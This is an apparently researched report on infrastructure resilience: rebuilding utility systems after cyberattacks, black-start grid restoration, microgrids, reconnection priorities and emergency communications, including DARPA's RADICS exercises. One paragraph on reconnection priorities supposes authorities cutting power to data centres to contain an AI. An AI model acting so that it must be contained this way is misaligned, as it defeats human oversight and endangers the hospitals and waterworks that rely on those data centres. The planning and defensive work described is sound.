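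*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, recommends that utilities be able to rebuild from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing on them. It also recommends storing a digital fingerprint with each installer. This is a short code calculated from the file, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Trusted copies can also expose tampering with equipment in service. In July 2026 at least one organisation found altered controller files after noticing that the programs at several of its sites were not what they should have been.

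Backups also need to go back far enough to predate an intrusion. SANS and E-ISAC think the intruders in Ukraine could have been inside the companies' networks for six months or more before they acted. A utility that keeps only its last three monthly backups might restore an intruder's access along with its own settings. McLaughlin describes Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China that has hidden in American infrastructure for years. After an intrusion that long, the safest way to rebuild may be from the original installation discs and a paper record of the settings, even if staff then have to repeat years of upgrades.

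Backups can't replace broken hardware. Some of the substation devices in Ukraine were beyond repair, so the companies needed new ones. If spares run short, SANS and E-ISAC suggest running the grid as several smaller sections that crews can recover one at a time. If the whole grid had gone dead, the companies would also have needed a black start, which means restarting the grid from generators that can start without outside electricity.

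### How isolation goes wrong

Isolated computers miss security updates. This does little harm while nobody outside can reach them, but it makes them easy targets when they reconnect. At the pace of late 2026, three months of isolation could leave a backlog of more than 3,000 fixes for the Linux kernel alone. Staff need time to install and test the important ones before reconnecting, so isolation lasts longer than the emergency.

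Isolated systems still need some files, usually brought in on USB sticks, which can also carry malware. Operators normally check the sticks on a separate scanning computer. The joint guide points out that this computer may not get its own updates during isolation either, so it could miss new malware. Making fewer transfers reduces the risk of infection, and one named person could approve each transfer.

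Many utilities pay an outside security firm to watch for intruders remotely, and cutting the network link also ends that monitoring. The utility's own staff then have to notice anything hostile still active inside the network. A data diode that sends activity records out would let the firm keep watching, though it could not intervene.

Manual operation also requires people who remember how to do it and equipment that still allows it. E&E News quotes American grid experts who recalled "Fred", a worker of an earlier generation who slept at the substation with his dog and changed settings when asked. Few utilities now have workers like him. An American official told the same publication in 2016 that a utility with staff in one small region can keep some manual control more easily than one spread over several states. American power companies are now working on ways to run the grid without its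 digital systems. Kauffman's *The 'MacGyver Project'* describes this work, which includes keeping the mechanical handles that let a worker open or close a circuit at a substation.

Some jobs, such as stopping a grid collapse like Spain's in 2025, have to be done too quickly for a human operator. Protective equipment in substations therefore has to keep working automatically, using its own local measurements, when the substations are cut off from outside networks.

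Cutting a link may also affect whoever is at the other end. Grid companies exchange measurements and schedules with their neighbours, and these links can help to stop a cascade, as they did in the Polish grid simulations. If a company isolates itself to keep out an intruder, both it and its neighbours lose some of that protection. The joint guide recommends that operators work through these effects with each other beforehand. iTnews cites the failure of the Australian telecoms company Telstra's network on 8 July 2026, which interrupted emergency calls, card payments and regional trains in Victoria.

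Finally, a waterworks cut off from data networks still depends on deliveries. To run in isolation for three months, it needs treatment chemicals and diesel for that whole period. According to the joint guide, operators are likely to compete for both, as well as for repair specialists. An operator that plans for three months but stocks only three weeks of chlorine can count on only three weeks of isolated operation.

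### Cost and the operators that cannot isolate

The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, and some have only one or two operators. Lee and Conway write that thousands of American utilities share IT contractors even for basic support, and that many need a state regulator's approval to spend money on cyber security. Funding isn't keeping pace with the threat, according to experts cited in the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Neither the Australian guidance nor the joint guide estimates the cost of isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate concedes that operators may struggle at first to isolate their systems completely. Hutchison, whose agency has no power to compel operators to act, says they may have to pay for changes to their systems.

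Measures cheaper than isolation might have prevented much of the trouble in July 2026. McLaughlin reports that the attackers targeted equipment left unprotected on the open internet, for example with its factory password unchanged. A small utility should fix these weaknesses before spending anything on three months of isolation. Such fixes would have done less against the intruders in Ukraine, who had spent months learning the companies' systems and had probably stolen staff log-ins.

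Small utilities can also avoid some of the cost by never connecting their systems to a network. Brandon Huston, of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, told McLaughlin that he had kept remote technology out of his system because securing it would take too much money, time and expertise. A plant like his is already nearly isolated, and its staff run it that way every day.

Others object to going back to manual control. Cris Thomas, a security specialist, told E&E News in 2016 that pursuing it at the expense of cyber defence would be "a step backward", and the head of Siemens USA argued that a smarter grid helps prevent blackouts. These are good reasons not to remove automation, but weaker reasons to remove the manual controls beside it, which cost little to keep and which Ukraine's crews needed.

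There is little evidence that utilities could last three months. Braham ran by hand for only hours. Ukraine's power companies spent months in manual mode, which is the closest thing to a long trial, but they had older equipment and staff who were used to breakdowns. A company with neither should treat three months as a target and test how many days it can manage now.

Some operators can't isolate their systems completely, because their service runs over the internet or their sites are too far apart to connect with their own cables. The joint guide recommends that they strengthen the boundary around whatever must stay connected and reserve separate fibres for vital systems where possible. If data must cross a phone company's network, they should treat that network as hostile, encrypt the data with dedicated devices and plan for the link to fail. Dividing a shared network by software settings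 is acceptable only as a stopgap. CISA (2026) still describes physical isolation as the "most risk-effective solution".

Under the guide, these operators should also be able to rebuild their vital systems quickly, because they are less likely to keep an intruder out. How quickly they need to rebuild depends on their buffer time. If a town's tanks hold 12 hours of water and its pump controllers take two days to rebuild, someone has to run the pumps by hand for the other 36 hours.

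## Restarting a power grid that has gone dead

Most power stations need electricity to start. A gas-fired station has to run pumps, fans and cooling equipment before it can produce power, and its generator needs a current to create its magnetic field. Most wind and solar farms have electronics that match their output to a live grid and shut down without one. If a whole grid goes dead, engineers can bring in power from a neighbouring country, as Spain did from France and Morocco in 2025. If the neighbouring grids are dead too, which an attack on several countries could cause, engineers need a black start, which uses generators that can start without outside power.

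Hydroelectric stations are well suited to restarting a dead grid because they need only a battery or a small diesel generator to open the valves that let water drive the turbines. In Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the electricity system, pays stations to be ready. It had 27 generators under contract, using gas, hydro, biomass, batteries, wind and cables to other countries (NESO, 2025). The cables help only if the country at the other end has power. Each provider must be able to start without power from the grid and keep a "power island" going, meaning a live area cut off from the rest of the grid. NESO's *Operability Strategy Report* warns that fossil-fuel stations are contributing less to this capability as they run less often.

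### From one generator to a grid

In this example with invented figures, an 80-megawatt (MW) hydro station has to start a 500 MW gas station some distance away. The gas station needs 25 MW for its pumps and fans, and operators keep another 20 MW in reserve, which leaves 35 MW for customers. They connect customers in blocks of a few thousand homes, and each block normally uses 5 MW.

A block that has been off for hours draws more power than usual when it reconnects. Fridges and electric heaters normally switch on and off at different times, but after a long outage the fridges are warm and the rooms are cold, so they all run at once. In this example, a block draws 10 MW at first and settles to 5 MW within an hour.

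| Time | Step | Load on the hydro station |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A diesel generator powers the hydro station's controls and valves | 0 MW |
| 0:30 | The hydro station reaches normal speed | 0 MW |
| 0:45 | Operators connect the first block | 10 MW |
| 1:00 | They energise the line to the gas station | 10 MW |
| 1:20 | Two more blocks are on | 30 MW |
| 1:30 | The gas station starts its pumps and fans | 55 MW |
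| 2:30 | The three blocks have settled | 40 MW |
| 2:40 | Two more blocks are on | 60 MW |
| 3:40 | Those two have settled, and operators connect a sixth | 60 MW |
| 5:30 | The gas station joins in | 55 MW, shared by both stations |

Operators connect some customers before the gas station partly because a long line with little load on it pushes the voltage up, the same effect that worked against Spain's emergency systems in 2025. They have to connect customers in small blocks because each block slows the generator, and the grid's frequency drops until the hydro station lets more water through. An operator who forgot the surge might connect seven blocks at once, expecting them to use the available 35 MW, when they would actually draw 70 MW. With the gas station's 25 MW, the total load would be 95 MW on an 80 MW hydro station. The hydro station would slow down and disconnect, and operators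 would have to start again from the first row.

The risk falls as the island grows. A 10 MW surge is an eighth of the hydro station's capacity but less than 2% of the two stations' combined capacity, so operators can connect larger blocks once the gas station is running.

Other islands will be growing in the meantime. Before operators join two of them, the voltages must match and the alternating currents must rise and fall together. If one island runs at 50.0 hertz and the other at 50.1, the currents line up for a moment every ten seconds. Operators bring the frequencies closer and close the switch when the currents line up. Closing it at the wrong moment can damage generators or shut down both islands.

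In Britain, NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27* assumes that the first block of customers gets power two and a half hours after NESO confirms the emergency, because control rooms first have to find out what still works, choose routes and issue instructions. Further blocks follow every ten minutes on average. The framework also assumes that the first block has a 5% chance of shutting down its island, and that NESO can carry out 12 local restart plans at the same time. If the islands' risks are independent, the chance that at least one fails at its first block is about 46%, so crews should be prepared to start some islands twice.

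The size of a block is also hard to predict. NESO calls demand after a national outage under-researched, since nobody knows how people and factories would behave. Rooftop solar adds to the uncertainty because a street with many panels may draw power at one hour and export it at another.

### Batteries, phones, fuel and staff

When a substation loses power, its batteries run the protective equipment, the data link and the mechanisms that open and close the circuit breakers. A control room can switch the substation remotely until the batteries run out, but after that someone has to go there.

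A delay can therefore cost more time than its own length. Take an invented region with 60 substations, each with a 12-hour battery, where the control room can bring six substations an hour back to life:

- If the restart begins at hour 2, the last substation is live at hour 12, just as the batteries run out.
- If it begins at hour 8, only 24 substations are live by hour 12. The other 36 have flat batteries. Six crews that need two hours for each visit can restore three an hour, so the last substation is live at hour 24.

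The restart began six hours late and finished 12 hours late. The company could recover some of that time by sending the crews out at hour 2 with portable generators to leave at 30 substations at the end of the queue. The crews could reach these substations before the batteries died, and the whole region would have power by about hour 17.

NESO assumes in its planning that the grid's remote control system and its most important remote sites can last 72 hours. Power stations should also be able to survive 72 hours without outside supply. By late 2025, the owners of stations with 83% of the generating capacity under NESO's agreements had confirmed that their stations would be able to do this by the end of 2026. Station owners must also tell NESO how long each station would take to rejoin the grid if outside power came back after 12, 24, 36 or 72 hours.

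Operators at many companies have to agree on every step, but NESO warns that landlines and mobile phones may work only briefly after a national outage. Backup phones and radio therefore have to be in place beforehand. Gas-fired power stations need fuel, and NESO's regional plans list gas terminals among the sites that need power early. Skilled staff may be the hardest resource to replace. In its draft framework, NESO scored a staff shortage at 3 out of 5 for likelihood and 4 out of 5 for impact. By May 2026 it had decided against recruiting more engineers for its own control room and was relying on training and exercises.

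### Britain's 24-hour target

Britain has never had a total shutdown, but in 2021 the UK government set a standard for recovering from one. It requires NESO to be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for having everything in place. Because the standard only requires the capability to meet those times, it doesn't guarantee when any particular home would get power back.

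Two years before the deadline, the country was well short of meeting the 24-hour target. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2025/26* (2024) put the average time to restore 60% of demand at 33.7 hours in its simulations. Restoring all demand took 97 hours, which is within the five-day limit but longer than the 72 hours that sites are required to last.

The biggest modelled improvement came from connecting blocks faster. NESO calculated that shortening the interval between blocks from the 25 minutes assumed in the simulations to ten would cut the average time to 60% by about a third, to roughly 22.6 hours. Shortening it to 20 minutes would cut the time by only 9%. The local network companies said they could manage ten minutes. In May 2026 NESO reported that this commitment had brought its modelled restoration time within the standard and that it was on track for the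 deadline. By then, generators accounting for 80% of capacity had confirmed that they met all the requirements.

The ten-minute interval isn't yet a binding rule. NESO had expected a change to the Grid Code, the industry's technical rulebook, to secure faster switching before the deadline. According to NESO's *GC0186* (2026), the final proposal won't reach Ofgem, the energy regulator, until May 2027. NESO calls the original date ideal but "not critical", since the companies support the target anyway.

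An average of 22.6 hours also leaves little margin under the 24-hour standard, because some of the simulated restarts would take longer than that. Real tests cover only parts of the process. Engineers on the working group for the code change noted that companies mostly run the simplest type, in which a station energises an isolated piece of equipment. Tests that energise a long line or join a distant part of the grid are rarer because they require taking equipment out of service. Britain will probably meet the standard formally at the end of the month, but only a real shutdown would show whether 24 hours is realistic.

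NESO's published assumptions allow for random faults, with a 2% chance of failure for each generating set, but they don't include an attacker who interferes with the restart.

### Restarting under attack: the RADICS exercises

The American defence research agency DARPA studied that problem from 2016 to 2020 in a programme called RADICS (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems). Its researchers built tools for a black start during a cyberattack and tested them in seven exercises. The first two took place in laboratories, according to Defense One (2018), and later ones on Plum Island, off Long Island in New York. The team built a small grid there, with real power lines and miniature substations in trailers, so that attackers could do damage without cutting power to anyone's home.

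CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* describes the November 2018 exercise. In the scenario, a cyberattack had left the region without power for weeks. One mock utility had to keep a vital building powered, and another had to help by using a generator to restore power to a chain of substations, which engineers call a crank path. Inflatable tubes above the building flapped as long as it had power.

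A team of hackers attacked throughout the exercise. Some of the 40 or 50 circuit breakers were compromised and communicated badly. On the day reporters visited, the participants had synchronised the two grids but were struggling to keep them stable. Later that day, the organisers launched an attack that wiped data and forced the participants to rebuild much of their network configuration. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, warned that teams who restored a link without securing it were "inviting even more problems".

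By the last exercise, in October 2020, three mock utilities had to work out how to supply each other. Staff from real utilities and the National Guard ran the tools, which researchers had run before. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes this handover as a key accomplishment, because tools that only their inventors can use would not help in an emergency. Twelve companies had sent teams by the end.

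The exercises suggest that crews restarting a grid under attack have to alternate between electrical work and computer security, securing each section before energising the next. False alarms also slowed the work, because researchers sometimes mistook normal grid behaviour for an attack.

DARPA reports that the tools could catch threats on the test grid but does not say how many hours they saved. The test grid was also tiny compared with a national one. T&D World says that a real restart of this kind might have to happen without power, phones or the internet, and that nobody had yet attempted one.

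### When control software cannot be trusted

Weiss told DARPA that a cyberattack can make a grid behave unexpectedly and can also "make the grid not tell you the truth". If a screen shows that a dead substation is live, nobody sends power there, and everything beyond it may stay without power too. A crew could be killed if the screen shows a live line as dead and they start work on it.

Operators in that position need a second source of information that doesn't pass through the suspect computers. The simplest is a worker at the substation with a meter and a radio. RADICS researchers also tried automated methods, including a separate layer of sensors and communication channels for emergencies. E&E News' *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* describes a balloon used to look for Wi-Fi hotspots and electromagnetic signals to map where power was flowing.

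Checking by hand is slow, and if it stretched the interval between blocks from ten minutes back to 25, NESO's average time to restore 60% of demand would return to about 33.7 hours, well beyond the 24-hour target. A utility under attack should therefore not base its fuel and battery plans on that target.

Engineers also need to predict what each switching step will do. DARPA says that engineers who lose their usual software have to spend weeks modeling tens of thousands of points on the grid by hand, often from incomplete data. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a program, SUGAR, that does this in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop. A utility could keep an offline laptop with SUGAR and a recent copy of its grid data, and printed switching plans in case the laptop fails.

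NESO is developing a tool that recommends restart routes to its engineers. It will draw on live data from the control room, so false readings could lead it to recommend a dangerous step. NESO says it can meet the standard without the tool. Its engineers should keep practising restarts without it.

### When large transformers are destroyed

A black start depends on most of the equipment still working. Transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it for towns, are the hardest part to replace. A large custom-built one takes months and sometimes years to arrive. Delivery times change with manufacturers' order books, so a utility should ask for a current delivery date for each transformer that has no spare.

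Suppose a city needs 300 MW at its evening peak and has three transformers that can each carry 150 MW. It can lose one and still meet peak demand, but if it loses two, half of that demand goes unmet every evening until a replacement arrives. The grid company would probably rotate the power cuts, and businesses could move some of their work to the night.

The wait grows if many grids lose transformers at once. If a factory makes 40 a year and receives orders for 120, the last customer waits three years, assuming the factory has power. Countries could shorten the queue by agreeing beforehand who would get the first ones. A spare in storage avoids the queue, but only if its voltage and connections fit and the company can move it. Large transformers can weigh hundreds of tonnes, so the company needs to check the route for weak bridges.

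### Microgrids

A microgrid is a group of generators, batteries and customers that can disconnect from the main grid and run by itself. A hospital, a waterworks and the streets between them might share one. If the main grid will be down for months, microgrids may be the only steady supply of electricity.

A solar microgrid needs a battery or generator that can set the frequency for the rest of the system, because most rooftop solar systems switch off when the grid fails. It also needs enough energy in the worst month. A pump that draws 50 kilowatts around the clock uses 1,200 kilowatt-hours a day. If a 400-kilowatt solar array produces 2,000 kilowatt-hours on a June day and 400 on a December day, it could run the pump all day in summer but only for eight hours in winter. A diesel generator could cover the rest, but the waterworks would then need fuel deliveries again.

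Microgrids can also help restart the main grid. NESO is setting up Distribution Restoration Zones, in which generators on local networks start an island of supply and expand it upwards to the national grid. It calculates that 1,000 MW of reliable supply from these zones in each region would cut the time to restore 60% of demand by about 21%, and 500 MW by about 12%. NESO planned to have four zones in 2026, and larger ones aren't likely before 2028. Many small generators cannot yet survive a long shutdown and lack reliable emergency communications.

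Microgrids that share a controller and take updates over the internet could fail together, so staff should be able to run each one with its data link unplugged.

### Who gets power first

In the first hours of a black start, operators decide who gets power largely by what helps the restart. They pick blocks of demand that are predictable and close to a live station, and they favour sites that help restore the rest of the grid, such as gas terminals and other power stations. A hospital may have to wait because its block is too large or too far away.

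Later in the restart, operators must choose who gets power first, and data centres complicate that choice. They use a lot of electricity and don't treat patients or pump water, but hospitals, banks and waterworks may rely on their computers. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Resilience Enhancement of Electricity-Computing Interdependency System against Contingency*, simulated a city with one data centre and an electricity supply between 20% and 100% of normal. They scored how well the city functioned on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared two fixed priority lists with a method that adjusted the data centre's share as the supply recovered.

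| Electricity available | Data centre low on the list | Data centre at the top | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.17 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Average over all levels | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

When supply was at 30% of normal, a data centre at the top of the priority list took all the power, and the rest of the city stopped functioning. At 60%, a data centre low on the list got too little power to provide the computing that the university and waterworks needed to function well. The adjusted method gave the data centre no power while supply was at 20–30%, then gave it more as supply recovered. The method's average score was 23–28% higher than those of the fixed lists.

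The principle is sensible, but the percentages depend heavily on how the study was set up. Zheng and Yang left out backup generators and batteries, which determine much of what happens in the first days. They gave hospitals and banks the highest weight and put waterworks a level below, an order few emergency planners would accept in a long outage. The average also weights every supply level equally, although a real city might spend four days at 30% and only a few hours at 80%.

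Planners can improve on a fixed priority list by taking into account how long each site's backup power will last. A waterworks with ten hours of diesel left should be reconnected before a hospital with 60, even if the hospital matters more. A data centre with two days of fuel can wait, and its owner could use the time to shut down everything except the computers that hospitals, banks and utilities need. Training new AI models, for example, can stop for a week without endangering anyone.

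If the authorities have cut the power to contain an AI, data centres may have to stay off even when there is electricity to spare. Hospitals and waterworks that rely on those data centres would have to manage without them until the authorities allow them back on. The grid company also needs to know which substations supply data centres, so that it doesn't restore power to a data centre along with the houses around it.

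## Keeping people and operators in touch when networks fail

Restarting a grid requires control rooms, power stations and repair crews to talk to each other when most phones have stopped working. Officials also have to tell the public where to find clean water, and people want to call an ambulance or find out whether their parents are safe. These groups need very different amounts of network capacity, so a town that can't keep its whole phone network running may still be able to meet the most urgent needs.

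### How much capacity each group needs

Operators need two-way contact between a limited number of known places, within minutes. For planning purposes, NESO assumes that Britain would run 12 local restart plans at once, each connecting a block of customers every ten minutes, for a total of 72 blocks an hour. If each block takes two minutes of conversation, that is 144 minutes of talk an hour, or three busy voice channels. Text needs even less capacity. In *Connectivity of a Broadcast Station Network*, Lindholm (1962) examined whether ordinary American radio stations could relay military orders after an attack, and considered a system of six to ten teletype channels. At 60 words a minute each, the channels would together carry about a page of text a minute.

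Officials can instruct the public over a single one-way channel, because everyone can listen to the same broadcast. A 3,000-character page takes 80 seconds to send at 300 bits per second, a modest speed for a shortwave data link.

An emergency service needs more phone lines than it uses on average, because calls come in bunches. Suppose a town of 60,000 people makes 60 emergency calls an hour, each lasting three minutes. The calls occupy three lines on average, but the town needs eight for fewer than 1% of callers to get an engaged tone.

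Calls to family would take up far more capacity than everything else. If everyone in the town made one three-minute call in the same four hours, the network would have to carry 750 calls at a time. If everyone sent a 100-character text instead, the messages would need about 3,300 bits per second, less than a single mobile call normally uses. Officials can free a lot of capacity by asking people to text instead of calling.

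Phone companies restricted landline and mobile calls for the first two days after Japan's 2011 earthquake, according to *Communication Problems After the Great East Japan Earthquake of 2011*. In the study's survey of 196 disaster medical teams, ease of connection was the most common need for future equipment, with 187 responses, followed by battery life, with 162. Only 65 teams mentioned the ability to send large amounts of data.

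### How phone and internet services fail

Mobile service usually fails first because masts lose power. Emergency calls are more likely to get through than ordinary ones, because a phone can make them over any company's network. ISPreview reports Ofcom's estimate that about two-thirds of the British population could still make an emergency call in a power cut of up to an hour, even though only a fifth of masts have an hour of backup power. The share falls in longer cuts.

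A battery is little help if it fails along with the equipment it powers. *Radio and Other Telecommunication Failures*, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), describes how flooding after a tsunami off Sumatra damaged both the power systems and the cabins that housed mast equipment.

A mast that still has power often can't connect two phones in the same street if it has lost its link to the operator's central computers. Alves and colleagues want future networks to do more of their computing locally, so that an area cut off from the centre can keep essential services running on its own.

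Many masts also need accurate time. Neighbouring masts that alternate between sending and receiving on one frequency must keep their clocks within about three microseconds of each other. If they lose the satellite signal that keeps them synchronised, each mast has to rely on its own clock. Two clocks that drift apart by one microsecond every eight hours would pass the limit after a day, and the masts would begin to interfere with each other.

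Internet routing can fail even when all the equipment has power. Routers exchange lists of the addresses they can reach, and a faulty change can make a working network unreachable. Most phone companies now carry calls over the same kind of equipment, so a routing fault can cut off calls as well as websites.

Satellite dishes and phones work without local phone masts but still depend on ground stations. Logistics Cluster's *Information and Communication Technology (ICT)*, a guide for aid workers, describes how remote connections typically reach the rest of the internet through a network operation centre. If that centre fails, dishes across a wide area can lose service even in clear weather. A call from a satellite phone to an ordinary phone also fails if the ordinary phone has no network.

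Old copper landlines drew their power from the telephone exchange, but newer ones run through a router that needs household electricity. Ofcom noted in *Consultation Resilience guidance and mobile RAN power back up* that this change would leave some customers more reliant on mobile networks in a power cut. Ofcom (2025) requires providers to offer an hour of free backup, but only to people who depend on a landline. A household with a good mobile signal may therefore not qualify, even though its nearest mast might stop working in the same power cut. In November 2024 the major providers signed a government checklist that commits them to providing more than an hour of backup.

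More than half of Ukraine's internet customers use a type of fibre network that needs no electricity between the provider's building and the home. In a blackout, a household on this kind of network can stay online with a small battery for its router, as long as the provider's equipment also has backup power.

### Rules on backup power at mobile masts

After the 2025 blackout, Spain's government announced minimum hours of mobile coverage during power cuts. Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (2026) describes a decree that would require operators to keep 75% of the population covered for four hours, starting with 50% in the first year and 65% in the second. Sites whose failure could affect several regions would have to run for 12 hours without mains power, and national control centres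 for 24. Companies that connect emergency call centres would need backup channels. El Español's *El nuevo decreto anti-apagones permitirá que las 'telecos' compartan con las torreras* (2026) reported on 26 October that the cabinet was close to approving the decree, which would let operators share the cost with the companies that own the towers.

Ukraine, where Russia has repeatedly attacked the power grid, asks for much more. The three largest operators must keep mobile service running for more than ten hours in a power outage, according to InternetUA's *Зв’язок понад 10 годин без світла* (2026), and the government plans to extend this period. ForUA's *Уряд посилює вимоги до мобільних операторів на випадок блекаутів* (2026) reports a further target for 2026–27 of having at least 70% of base stations able to run for 72 hours without grid power.

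Official figures suggest that most of Ukraine's mobile network can already keep running through long power cuts. InternetUA's *Чи витримає мобільний зв’язок блекаути* (2026) cites the digital ministry's figures for November, when 92% of base stations could run for up to eight hours on batteries and 70% for more than three days on generators. The ministry admits that official statistics don't always match local coverage, and it asks people to report places where the signal disappears as soon as the power fails. Regulators elsewhere could cheaply collect the same kind of reports.

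The generators also need people to run them. More than 2,300 Ukrainian municipal workers have taken a free course in operating them, according to InternetUA's *Зв’язок під час блекаутів* (2026). One regional exercise used 74 mobile crews for 93 base stations. After an attack on 9 August 2026, Odesa went almost three days without steady power, but the regional authorities and operators kept more than 71% of the network working.

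Britain's revised guidance sets no minimum hours of backup. The text that ISPreview quotes asks operators to protect against loss of mains power and timing "for a significant period of time" where possible, and suggests that they consider communities that a power cut would hit especially hard. A minister told Parliament in May 2026 that the government had no detailed figures on backup at rural masts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mobile Phones* (2026). British planners therefore have to ask the operators for them. Denmark announced on 19 November that it would require more backup power, but the announcement gave no minimum hours either, according to Teige's *Will Denmark’s Phones Stay On?* (2026).

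Spain's four hours of backup power would cover most ordinary power cuts. In a two-week outage, even a Ukrainian mast with three days of fuel would need several refills, so operators and officials need ways to communicate that don't use the public networks.

### Comparing the fallbacks

The ranges and capacities below are typical values, and local hills, buildings and equipment can change them a great deal.

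| Fallback | Range | Capacity | Power needed | Works without the internet? | What else could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility-owned radio | Tens of kilometres from each hilltop relay | A few conversations at once | Batteries or a generator at each relay | Yes, unless the relays are linked through it | Relays on the same towers as mobile masts |
| Utility-owned fibre | The utility's whole area | Very high | Power at both ends and at any amplifiers | Yes, with its own routers | Cables in the same ducts or on the same bridges as public ones |
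| Shortwave radio | Hundreds to thousands of kilometres | One conversation or slow text per channel | A car battery for a small set; kilowatts for a large station | Yes | Solar storms and deliberate interference |
| Satellite phone | Most of the world | One call or text per phone | A small battery | Partly; it depends on the ground stations | Failure of a ground station, or too many users |
| Broadcast radio | Tens of kilometres on FM; hundreds on medium wave | One-way, to any number of listeners | Hundreds of watts or more to send; a few batteries to listen | Yes, if the studio can reach the transmitter | An internet link between studio and transmitter |
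| Couriers | As far as they can travel in the time | Large, but slow | Fuel, or food for someone on a bicycle | Yes | Shortage of fuel, or blocked roads |
| Printed instructions | Wherever someone has delivered them | Only what is on the page | None | Yes | Advice that is out of date |

A utility's obvious first choice is its own radio and fibre. Broadcast radio suits messages to the public. *The Power of Radio to Promote Health and Resilience in Natural Disasters* describes a portable station with a 600-watt FM transmitter that packs into two 20-kilogram suitcases and some flight cases. Aid workers can hand out solar or wind-up receivers, which need no special skill to use. But listeners need receivers before the power fails. *Household disaster preparedness and information sources*, a survey after a 2007 storm in Australia, found that emergency radio was important when electricity was out,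 and that more needed to be done to ensure households had the equipment to receive it.

Several of these fallbacks can fail together, even ones that seem independent. A severe solar storm could disrupt both shortwave radio and satellite phones. Utility radio, broadcast transmitters and motorcycle couriers may all run out of fuel in the same week. An internet outage could take a radio station off the air if its studio sends programmes to the transmitter online, and could also stop "radio" handsets that rely on the mobile network.

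Shortwave can also depend on the internet. One large transmitter can cover an enormous area. *International Radio for Disaster Relief On the Air Trial*, from ARRL, the American amateur radio association, gives the example of a station in Bangalore that reaches Indonesia and north-western Australia. But the relief project it describes coordinates its frequencies online. If the internet is down, stations need a printed schedule of who transmits when and on which frequency.

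A planner can look for such overlaps by listing the power supply, fuel, site, cables, clock and software that each fallback uses. Two fallbacks that share an entry may fail together. The planner should also ask whether an official order to shut down data networks would cover the utility's own fibre. If it would, the utility needs either an exemption in advance or enough voice radio to operate without the fibre.

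### A shortwave network for the whole world

Shortwave radio reaches distant places because its signals bounce off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. The American military's shortwave network needs no fixed equipment between its stations. Hackaday's *Radio Apocalypse HFGCS the Backup Plan for Doomsday* (2024) calls this ideal for a backup, though an enemy may be able to disrupt the bounce. The network's large antennas can handle 25,000 watts.

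Denkenberger and colleagues proposed a civilian communications network for a global catastrophic infrastructure loss (GCIL), meaning a loss of electricity and industry across much of the world that lasts months or more. They estimated that it would cost $5 million, based on component costs in an appendix. The network would have ten large two-way stations able to transmit across oceans and 4,000 small receivers, each with its own backup power. Each receiver would connect to a laptop and printer so that people could print messages and pass them on. According to unpublished mapping work, about 80% of the world's population would live within 40 kilometres of a receiver, roughly a day's journey without motor transport.

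The first message would tell people that a plan exists and they need not panic. Instructions on water, food and shelter would follow. The network could also establish whether an outage was local, regional or global, which people without working phones can't easily find out. The equipment would stay unplugged from the grid until needed, and Denkenberger and colleagues expect it to last for decades if it is tested regularly.

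At first almost all communication would go one way, so nobody at the ten stations would know whether people had received or understood the message. Denkenberger and colleagues therefore want to add working two-way radios in many cities over the following months. They also suggest using horses, smoke signals and mirrors that flash sunlight for some shorter distances.

Getting messages across the last 40 kilometres may be the hardest part. With 4,000 receivers for 80% of humanity, each one serves about 1.6 million people. Printing one sheet for every 50 people would take 32,000 sheets, or 64 packs of paper, and 27 hours of continuous printing at 20 pages a minute. Someone would then have to carry the sheets to the villages. A local radio station or a loudspeaker could spread the message faster.

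Rivers, who belongs to the same research group as Denkenberger, ALLFED, describes a larger version with about a dozen global stations, several hundred two-way sets run by trained staff, and a few thousand receivers. The two-way sets send their signals almost straight up, so they come down within a few hundred kilometres and reach places behind hills. Rivers estimates $2–10 million for construction and shipping, but says a project of this kind could reasonably cost tens or hundreds of millions in total, depending on how densely it covers the world. It is therefore safer to treat $5 million as the price of a bare minimum. Rivers also suggests giving sets to power stations and substations to help with a black start.

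A town can begin with radios that people already own. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that there may be 1.5 million amateur shortwave stations worldwide, but left them out of their design to be cautious. A planner could ask the local radio club which members have battery-powered sets and would be willing to operate them at the town hall.

### Checking that an order is genuine

A receiver that prints every message on a given frequency will print false ones too. Anyone with a strong enough transmitter could tell people to leave a city or avoid a safe well. AI tools can also imitate a particular person's voice in a live conversation, so a repair crew can't rely on recognising the control engineer's voice.

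Pre-agreed codes on paper can help substation crews check that an order really comes from the control room. The control room and each substation keep identical sheets of random codes, delivered by hand before the emergency. When an order comes in, the crew names a row on the sheet, the caller reads out the code, and both cross it off. An impostor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a four-digit code. Three guesses a day for 90 days raise the chance of at least one correct guess to about 2.7%, or about 0.03% with six-digit codes.

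If a code proves only that the caller has the sheet, an intruder who controls the phone line could let the real code through and change the order from "open" to "close". To prevent this, each row can list a different code for each order, so the code for "open" won't work for "close". The sheets also have limits. At 20 orders a day, a substation would use 1,800 rows in three months, and a photo of the sheet on a hacked phone would reveal the codes. If each substation has its own sheet, a theft exposes only that substation.

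In a call-back, the crew hangs up and rings the control room on a number from a printed list. This protects against a caller who fakes the displayed number, but not against an intruder who controls the telephone exchange and can redirect the call. Attackers can also keep the line busy, as they did to a Ukrainian call centre in 2015. Confirming over a different system is safer, for example by radio if the order came by phone.

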